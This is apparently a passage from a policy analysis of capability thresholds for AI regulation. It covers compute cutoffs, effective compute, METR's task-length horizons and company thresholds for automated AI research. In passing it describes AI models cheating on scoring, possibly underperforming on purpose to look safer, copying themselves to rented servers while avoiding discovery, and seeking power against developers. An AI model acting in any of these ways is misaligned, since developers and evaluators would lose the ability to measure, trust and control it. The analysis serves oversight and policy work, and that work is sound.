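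According to the 2025 article, the compute used for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. That pace could not last long. If reinforcement learning starts at a tenth of pre-training compute, one tenfold increase makes the two equal, and after that it can grow only as fast as developers' total budgets allow. In February 2026, Epoch AI wrote that there was too little public data on reinforcement learning compute to work out a reliable trend.

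Reinforcement learning can also change which models a compute cutoff near the frontier would catch. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training and used a smaller model. For a time, OpenAI's newest flagship was therefore not the model it had trained with the most compute, though Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this.

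### Training on another model's output

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, which can keep a capable model below a compute cutoff. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its larger teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Generating synthetic training text can take more compute. For phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, it took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget.

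These methods reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities but do less to create new ones. Epoch AI explains that a developer whose largest training run used 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to reproduce that model's abilities with less compute, but not to reach higher ones with the same 10²⁵ FLOP. In Pilz and colleagues' terms, distillation has an access effect but little performance effect. It therefore adds to the number of capable models below the cutoff, but regulators could usually have examined the teacher model first. If nobody found a dangerous capability in the teacher, the student may inherit it without setting off any trigger.

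### Extra computation when people use the model

A model can also become more capable without more training. Its user can have it reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might, with enough extra computation for each answer, match a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass. The smaller figure is a tenth of the European cutoff, and existing rules count only the computation used in training.

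Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 did much better on tests when it had access to tools, although its training compute was the same.

The computation needed to answer questions at a given level of capability is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated this decline from the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition keeps these prices close to costs, so after adjusting for cheaper hardware, a fall in price mostly reflects better methods. Tadepalli uses an estimate of this kind, that the computation needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond falls about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, an answer that takes 100 units of computation today would take about ten in two years.

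This may matter less for the most demanding uses. Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only with very large amounts of computation, it may need a large data centre, which governments could already be monitoring. Such monitoring would not help with a danger that arises at ordinary levels of use.

### Revising the cutoff or counting more

The simplest repair is to revise the cutoff regularly. The EU's AI Act provides for this but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, gives no formula. That paper also cites a proposal to raise the European cutoff to 10²⁶ and review it periodically, whereas Barnett argues for lowering cutoffs as efficiency improves. Raising the cutoff keeps a reporting rule focused on the leaders, but a ban needs a falling cutoff because it has to stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

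Regulators also have to revise the cutoff often. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a cutoff revised annually can be out of date by a factor of three, or by a factor of ten at Epoch AI's tenfold rate. And a new cutoff does not help if developers are changing how they use compute. Epoch AI argues that periodic updates could deal with better pre-training, but that nobody understands the newer methods well enough to know what the new cutoff should be.

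Another option is to count the compute used in every stage of development. Current rules include much of the later training, but Epoch AI found that they left out reward models, which are separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. Rules could also count the compute used to train reward models and teacher models.

Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would prevent the misses caused by leaving it out, but it would also cause false alarms. Suppose a teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a developer uses it to train a tiny student with another 10²² operations. The student's total would be just over 5 × 10²⁵, five times the European cutoff, even if the student could do very little. Every other student of that teacher would exceed the cutoff too.

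A longer list of stages is also harder to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the jurisdictions it studied has an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report. Even a complete and accurate total would count an operation of reinforcement learning the same as one of pre-training.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is meant to account for improvements in training methods by measuring what compute achieves. In its simplest form, it is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency over a baseline. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, using methods three times as efficient as the baseline, has an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the efficiency figure is right, a cutoff set in effective compute does not weaken as methods improve.

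*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the term "effective compute" differently, combining cheaper hardware, larger investments and better algorithms into one growth rate of about tenfold a year. A law that used the term would have to specify a definition and a baseline.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 required the company to repeat its full set of safety tests when a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo them. As in METR's template, that meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it had no measure of their effect. The officer in charge of the policy could also order the tests at any time.

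The fourfold rule would apply about every 15 months if efficiency triples each year and a developer's training compute stays the same. If its training compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the rule applies about every six months, which happens to match the calendar rule.

The fourfold rule only led to more testing, so a false alarm wasted some of Anthropic's evaluators' time. The rule was also less general than it sounds, because Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on data relevant to the dangers it had listed, such as text about coding and science. A model that had improved mainly in some other field might not have reached the fourfold mark, although the six-month rule would eventually have led to testing anyway. Anthropic called the method "an open research question" and said it might replace the measure.

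The policy defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the performance gain the baseline model would get from K times as much training compute. To measure it, a developer trains models of different sizes with the baseline methods, plots their performance against their training compute, and finds the point on the curve that matches the new model's performance. If the baseline model took 10²⁵ operations and the matching point is at 4 × 10²⁵, effective compute has increased fourfold.

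An outsider would struggle to do this because the baseline methods and training data are usually secret and training the series of models is expensive. Smaller models would cost less to train, but they may give the wrong answer if Gundlach and colleagues are right that gains depend on scale. The result also depends on the choice of baseline. In their example, the same series of models gains 63% a year against one baseline and nothing against another.

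A regulator can't solve this problem by assuming that a company's models are all about equally efficient. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after adjusting for training compute, developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Suppose a regulator knows only that a model took 10²⁵ operations to train and came from a developer of average efficiency. If the spread is even on both sides of the average, the model's effective compute could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is a range extending far above and below the European cutoff. The spread was 186-fold on a test of difficult mathematics, so the range also depends on the test used.

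Another drawback of effective compute, which Heim and Koessler pointed out, is that nobody can confirm it until there is a model to test. A regulator whose tests are good enough to confirm it already has a capability score, and could set the cutoff on that score without converting it into a number of operations.

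## The length of task an AI can complete

The people who write a rule should be able to understand the score that triggers its legal duties. A time horizon is measured in hours of human work, whereas a score of 160 on Epoch AI's index means little without the rest of the scale. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has called METR's time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

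### From human hours to a horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took while checking the task.

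METR then gives an AI model the same tasks, along with software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on each. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

P(success) = σ(β · (log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, H is the model's 50% horizon, and σ is the same function as in the formula for Epoch AI's index. The slope β is how far the log odds of success fall, in logits, each time the task length doubles. A fall of one logit divides the odds by about 2.7. When t equals H, the bracket is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

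Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of one logit per doubling. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, which is 1.39 logits above even odds. The model's 80% horizon is therefore 1.39 doublings shorter than four hours, or 4 / 2^1.39, which is about one and a half hours.

Real curves can be much flatter. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.57. The table compares the two slopes for a model with a four-hour horizon.

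| Task length | Chance of success, slope of 1 | Chance of success, slope of 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 88% | 76% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 12% | 24% |
| 32 hours | 5% | 15% |

With the flatter slope, the model's 80% horizon is only about 45 minutes, but the model also has a fair chance of completing tasks several times longer than its 50% horizon. Task length is then a weaker predictor of whether the model will complete a task, and a cutoff at any particular horizon distinguishes less clearly between models.

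At the task length where a model succeeds 50% of the time, it may still complete some tasks reliably and fail others every time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore help an attacker mainly with that last group.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI spends working on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

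### Readings from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

The first set of results, in March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019. In January 2026 METR revised its tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53, mostly to correct confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to cheat on. It also changed the software it uses to run the tests.

| | Original version | January 2026 revision |
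|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old results for the earliest models) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-5's 50% horizon | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

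METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by more than half, although the model had not changed. A rule with a three-hour cutoff would have exempted GPT-5 in December and covered it in January. The new estimate was within the old confidence interval, but under a legal cutoff a model is either covered or exempt. METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which partly explains why the recent trend looks faster.

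The longest tasks are the weakest part of the revised suite. METR had people complete only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the human times for the other 26. A model's measured horizon in that range therefore depends heavily on judgements of how long the tasks would take a person.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. It then corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following noise in the data. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the new estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with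 a notice, still there in August, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the current tasks.

METR published a new version of the chart on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The test can now measure longer tasks than before, but METR also says in the post's full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

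Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's method also ignores people's failed attempts, and accounting for them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also affect the doubling time.

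Doubling the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult tasks of each length were for 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both gains are tenfold. Outside that range, the relationship is close to METR's straight line. A regulator could reasonably extrapolate from a cutoff of several hours, but a cutoff of five minutes would select nearly the same models as one of 25.

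### Long tasks as a prerequisite for harm

The argument for a trigger based on task length is that a model can't pose certain dangers unless it can keep a long piece of work together. A model that copied itself to a rented server, for example, would have to pay the bills, repair faults and avoid discovery for weeks, with each decision depending on the results of earlier ones. Running a covert influence campaign or doing the work of an AI research team would have similar requirements. Rule-makers can therefore use the trigger to guard against long operations without knowing their purpose in advance.

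METR's definition of a task suits this argument. Its typical multi-hour task is like debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand copies of the model could solve one each.

Long operations also require a model to be reliable at each stage. If an operation has ten stages and the model has a 50% chance of completing each one, it will complete all ten about one time in 1,000. At 80% per stage it will succeed about 11% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. A model that can notice and repair its errors will do better than this, but the 50% horizon may still be the wrong one to use for some threats. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at high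 reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%.

METR relied on the prerequisite argument when it assessed GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It considered whether the model could greatly accelerate AI research, survive and spread outside its developer's control, or strategically sabotage researchers' work. METR argued that a model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was unlikely to be capable enough to cause a catastrophe in any of these ways.

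For that argument to work, the measured horizon had to be close to the real one. A model that deliberately did badly would look safer than it was. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, and the review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. If a law used the horizon as a trigger, evaluators would need similar access to the developer.

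GPT-5's horizon alone doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous. The curve implied by its two published horizons puts its chance of completing a 40-hour task at about 9%. That extrapolates far beyond most of METR's tasks, so the true figure could be much lower, but it isn't zero. The case that GPT-5 isn't dangerous is stronger for an operation that requires many such tasks in a row, since a 9% chance at each would leave almost no chance of completing them all.

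This kind of reassurance also goes out of date quickly. Six months after GPT-5's release, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by November GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of a working week. Evaluators can no longer dismiss week-long operations on the ground that models fail at tasks longer than an afternoon.

Anthropic used task length to prompt preparation rather than to rule dangers out. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set a checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic regarded this ability as a step toward automated AI research and toward other abilities that might deserve similar attention, such as a model copying itself. It aimed to have stronger protection against model theft in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

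The phrase "other abilities" made the checkpoint partly a catch-all trigger, and the precaution it called for would help against many dangers. But models crossed the whole range the checkpoint covered in about ten months. This comparison is rough, because Anthropic's checkpoint didn't use METR's horizon. OpenAI's o3, for which METR first published a result in April 2025, had a horizon of two hours on the revised tasks. Opus 4.6 was past eight hours by February 2026.

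The same arithmetic gives an idea of how much notice a horizon trigger could provide. If a danger requires a horizon of 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work, and the cutoff is 40 hours, the gap is two doublings, which take a little over seven months at the latest rate. If the measured horizons are too low by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the model is already 1.2 doublings past the cutoff when it sets off the trigger, and the notice shrinks to about three months. If they are too high by the same factor, the notice grows to more than 11 months. As with compute, nobody knows the level at which an unlisted danger would appear.

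### What software tasks leave out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 10-hour horizon in software and a horizon one hundredth as long in another field would struggle there with tasks longer than six minutes. A model may also be much better at some other dangerous kind of work than at programming, and a catch-all trigger on the software horizon would then miss it.

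The software horizon can still serve as a general measure, because it closely tracks Epoch AI's index across models. But its value in hours applies to software, and a regulator can't assume the same number holds for biology or persuasion.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be scored automatically. The people METR timed had little background knowledge of each task, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone familiar with the project might finish much sooner. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

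Training is one likely reason. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for much of coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks in METR's November update that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models are also improving, and METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

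OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a similar gap inside the company, where its models do worse on work that employees assign than on METR's original tasks. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. The kind of task can therefore matter as much as its length, even within one company's technical work.

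Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the usual charts are badly misleading. Naam converted models' scores on Epoch AI's index into METR horizons and compared them with horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the converted figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the best models at the start of September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI.

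These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in ability. They compare real work with an extrapolation from an index, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If a quarter of the requests at every length are impossible, even a perfect model has no 80% horizon. But OpenAI, METR and Naam all find a difference in the same direction, large enough that a regulator should not read "40 hours" as a week of an employee's ordinary work.

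On some projects, measured horizons understate what agents can do. Cotra points to agents that have written a web browser and a compiler for the C programming language, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' measured horizons. These projects had exceptionally precise specifications, and Cotra guessed in March that the horizon for such work was already above 100 hours.

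A tidy test can therefore overstate some dangers and understate others. Hacking resembles METR's tasks because a hacker can check at once whether an attack has worked. Deceiving an organisation for months and choosing a productive direction for weapons research both give slower and more ambiguous feedback. For harms of that sort, a long horizon on METR's tidy tasks may be a false alarm, because the model may still lack the judgement they require. An unlisted danger could be of either type.

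Other harms don't require long tasks. An expert might take ten minutes to explain why an experiment keeps failing, but that explanation could save someone months of work on a biological weapon. Brief conversations that each nudge a user toward a political view are also short tasks by METR's definition, even if a million of them have a large combined effect. A horizon trigger offers little protection against a model that is unusually good at either.

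People can also divide a long operation into pieces that a weaker model can handle. Cotra notes that longer projects are usually easier to divide. Debugging one small fault is hard to share among several people, but a month's work on a shop's website can be split into parts such as a payment page and a stock list. A criminal group that planned an operation and gave a model one piece at a time could succeed with a model whose horizon was much shorter than the whole operation.

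### When a model outgrows the test

A test is saturated when the best models succeed at nearly everything in it. To find a model's horizon, the task length at which its chance of success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved all but five of them at least some of the time. A model with a 20-hour horizon and one with a 60-hour horizon would get similar results on a suite like that, so the estimated horizon depends on a handful of tasks and on which curve METR fits to the results.

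Under a rule with a 24-hour cutoff, Opus 4.6 appears to be exempt because its best estimate is 12 hours, but the interval around that estimate extends to 66 hours. The whole interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the latest rate. If the regulator applies the duty only when the bottom of the interval exceeds the cutoff, the rule will miss models until long after they have probably crossed it. If the regulator applies the duty once the top of the interval exceeds the cutoff, the rule will cover those models earlier but also cover many that are still far below the cutoff.

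A saturated test can still support a low cutoff. The bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above five hours, so METR's old suite could show that the model had passed a four-hour cutoff. It could not show that a model was still below 40 hours. Because a trigger is meant to catch dangerous models, the sensible default is to apply the duty once the test can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the cutoff. Developers would then have a reason to help pay for harder tests, which could exempt them. As with other crude triggers, this default suits a light duty, such as running more evaluations.

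If the length of task an AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a test suite with a ceiling ten times higher will be saturated again after about a year. Calibrating a harder suite also takes a lot of skilled work. Having three people attempt each of 30 tasks that take a working week would require 3,600 hours, and the result would still rest on only three measured times per task. Estimating the human times takes less work but has the same weakness as METR's January revision.

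METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and does not promise to measure every important release. In August its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. A legal trigger could not depend on a voluntary programme with such gaps. Someone would have to be responsible for measuring every model near the cutoff before its release, with an agreed set of tools. The choice of tools can change the result. On the same original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with METR's old testing software and 164 minutes with the new one.

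Task length may stop being a useful scale. Cotra suspects that most software projects of many months are collections of shorter tasks. If that were entirely true, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way will fully work, because people on large projects benefit from an understanding of the whole that written records don't capture, and because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. But it might work for a surprisingly large class of projects. For those projects, a cutoff at a one-year horizon would be far too late, since the model could have been capable of year-long operations from the time it could do two-week tasks. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team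 of people would need, which would give less credit for work that is long only because one person is doing it.

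## Automated AI research as a warning of many dangers at once

An AI that can complete a long software project may also be able to do the work of the people who build AI. Automated AI research is already one of the three most common entries on company risk lists, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Unlike those two, a better way of training models is not harmful in itself. Companies list AI research because of the abilities it could lead to, and nobody can predict all of them. A trigger based on automated AI research therefore also works as a catch-all for dangers that the lists don't name.

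### Karnofsky's case for a tripwire

Karnofsky's tripwire covers AI that can do everything the main research teams at a top AI company do, for about the same total cost. It also covers AI that, by any mechanism, dramatically speeds up progress compared with 2022 to 2024. He gives three reasons for having it.

Automating AI research could create a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In 2024 the leading research teams probably had no more than a few hundred people each. A company whose model could do their work could run many copies of it, which might be like hiring hundreds of thousands more researchers. AI could then become far better than people at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and fields such as robotics, bringing "quickly emerging, difficult-to-predict risks". Rapid changes in training methods could make models more likely to develop dangerous goals.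 A company or country only a few months ahead could end up with vastly more capable AI than anyone else.

Karnofsky also expects AI to master AI research before other kinds of research, because developers are especially likely to train their models for it, experiments give results fairly quickly, and little of the work is physical. His remaining reason is that AI research requires general skills. A group of models that can finish a complex research project has shown that it can carry out many steps, coordinate, and recover from unexpected problems, and these abilities would also help with a large harmful project.

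These reasons match the three routes from general ability to an unlisted danger. The feedback loop is the production route, the expected order of abilities relies on a shared cause, and the general skills are prerequisites. If one route fails for a particular danger, the trigger may still catch it through another.

Karnofsky relies on this breadth when choosing his other tripwires. He left some out because one already on the list seemed a good proxy or early warning sign for them, and his example is the variety of risks from AI that could do research on its own in many fields. He also thinks that tests of long research and engineering projects partly cover planning, coordination and evasion of oversight. But he doesn't expect AI research to stand in for every risk, and his list has five other tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for hacking and one for persuasion.

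Unlike most general alarms, the tripwire also comes with a suggested response. Karnofsky wants developers to protect the model against state-backed thieves and prepare to detect a model that seeks power against their wishes. He also thinks restraining a race may require regulation and international agreements. These measures don't require knowing which new ability will come first.

He calls the largest of these risks "speculative and highly debatable". He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had added an AI research threshold to its policy two months before his paper and had given two of the same reasons, but this agreement is not independent support.

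### The company definitions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has a threshold for AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Zinner (2026) was still quoting the same definition in mid-November, in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

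Anthropic currently tests only AI research, which it expects to suit the present strengths of AI systems and finds easier to assess than the other fields. It adds that faster AI research could by itself make all the other listed threats "(and more)" develop very quickly. The words in brackets extend the argument to threats that are not on the list. Ease of testing is a reason to start with AI research, but it doesn't show that a model that does badly there would also do badly at weapons research.

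There are two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do the same work for $5 billion would meet the threshold. Models that could replace only nine-tenths of the staff would not meet it at any cost.

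The other way to meet the threshold is through acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the normal rate, and automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. "Normal" here means both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Because expectations count, a company can meet the threshold before its measurements show a doubling, and Anthropic said in November that it had done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold.

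Anthropic changed the acceleration test in July to settle an awkward case. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools brought it back to normal. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the slowdown might continue to offset the help from AI. The decision is sensible if the worry is that new dangers will arrive faster than evaluators can find them. But in such a case Anthropic would depend heavily on AI for its research, which brings the risks to oversight that *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* separates from the risks of speed. Its models would also have much of the general skill that Karnofsky treats as a warning. Neither part of the threshold would apply unless the models could replace the entire research staff.

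The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was revising in August, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

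In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels. One applied when the use of AI had made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, though the framework didn't specify how much faster. The other applied to AI that could fully automate the work of "any team" at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean every such team or just one, and a model would probably be able to automate one team's work much sooner than every team's.

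All three companies use a test of what AI can replace and a test of how fast progress has become. Of their thresholds, only OpenAI's High level clearly describes AI as an assistant, so it should give the earliest warning. In March 2025, Anthropic also had an earlier threshold, for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work. Its current policy has a single threshold, although Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier ones with lighter duties.

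### Why double the pace means 81-fold

Anthropic's policy gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year a developer's training compute triples and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase, so doubling the pace means achieving 81-fold growth in one year. An 18-fold increase, though twice the normal figure, equals only about 1.3 years of normal progress.

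AI researchers can improve algorithms much faster than anyone can build data centres. If the developer's compute still only triples, its algorithms have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient for the overall pace to double. Under these assumptions, the developer needs three years of normal algorithmic progress in one year.

Forethought sets its danger threshold at exactly that point, when the pace of software progress triples. Software progress here includes better data, prompts and tools as well as algorithms. If the compute needed to train a given model used to halve every year, it would now halve every four months and fall to an eighth within a year. Forethought estimates that AI would probably have to automate more than three-quarters of AI research tasks to triple the pace. It sets its first warning sign earlier, when the pace doubles.

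The table puts these speeds on the scale of Anthropic's example, treating software and algorithmic progress as the same thing. Its last column shows how long effective compute would take to grow fourfold, the increase after which METR's template calls for a new round of tests.

| Speed | Pace of algorithmic progress | Effective compute after one year | Time for a fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
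| Normal | 1× | 9× | 7.6 months |
| Forethought's warning sign | 2× | 27× | 5 months |
| Forethought's danger threshold | 3× | 81× | 3.8 months |
| Anthropic's acceleration test | 3× | 81× | 3.8 months |
| OpenAI's Critical level | 9× | about 59,000× | 1.5 months |

The figures for OpenAI serve only to compare speeds, since its definition requires several months at that pace, not a whole year. Still, the companies describe very different situations under one heading. At the pace OpenAI specifies, evaluators who needed three months to test a model thoroughly would finish two rounds behind. OpenAI's alternative test, for a superhuman research scientist, might apply sooner.

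The comparison also depends on how much of normal progress comes from compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the combined growth is 15-fold. Doubling that pace means 225-fold growth in a year. If compute still grows fivefold, algorithms have to improve 45-fold, which is almost three and a half years of normal algorithmic progress. A developer therefore needs more automation to reach Anthropic's threshold if more of its progress has come from buying chips.

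### Forethought's early warning signs

A developer can't immediately tell that the pace of progress has doubled, because progress is uneven and a lucky discovery can look like a trend. Forethought therefore proposes that developers measure software progress every two months and check for three years' worth of progress, at the 2020 to 2023 pace, within 18 months. If training requirements halved every year at that pace, this would be an eightfold reduction. One year's worth within six months would be enough if it is highly likely, not merely plausible, that AI is responsible. A developer that finds the 18-month speed-up but doesn't know its cause should pause at least temporarily while it investigates.

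These windows make false alarms rarer but delay the warning. If the pace of progress tripled overnight, it would take nine months for the most recent 18 months to contain three years of progress. Even the six-month window would take three months to trigger. The developer would be past Forethought's danger threshold throughout that delay.

Forethought's second warning sign, a test of the models themselves, avoids this delay. A developer might choose ten AI research tasks and argue that a model unable to do at least five of them without help could not accelerate progress much. It must be very unlikely that a model could fail the test and still triple the pace of progress, but the test need not measure how large the acceleration would be. If a model passes, the developer could pause, let a few employees use it, and run a randomised trial of its effect on their productivity.

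Among other protections, Forethought proposes that companies limit how fast they improve their models, partly because dangers nobody is testing for are more likely to emerge when staff have less time to explore each model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive has since included similar speed limits among five principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026). These limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI with little human involvement. Anthropic also plans a policy framework on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

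### Whether scarce chips would slow the loop

Copies of an AI researcher are useful only if they have work to do, and the number of chips limits how many experiments they can run. A company with 300 researchers and 100,000 chips has over 300 chips for each person's experiments. If it adds 300,000 AI researchers, each researcher has about a third of a chip, and less once the company sets aside the chips needed to run the AI researchers themselves.

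The effect on a single project is easy to calculate. Let w be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for experiments, and suppose that AI does everything else k times as fast. The project as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / k)

If half of research time is spent waiting and AI does the rest 10 times as fast, the speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Doing the rest 100 times as fast raises this only to 1.98, and it can never reach 2. If waiting takes up a fifth of the time, doing the rest 10 times as fast gives a speed-up of about 3.6. Whether a developer could triple its pace may therefore depend more on how much of its research time is spent waiting than on how capable its AI is.

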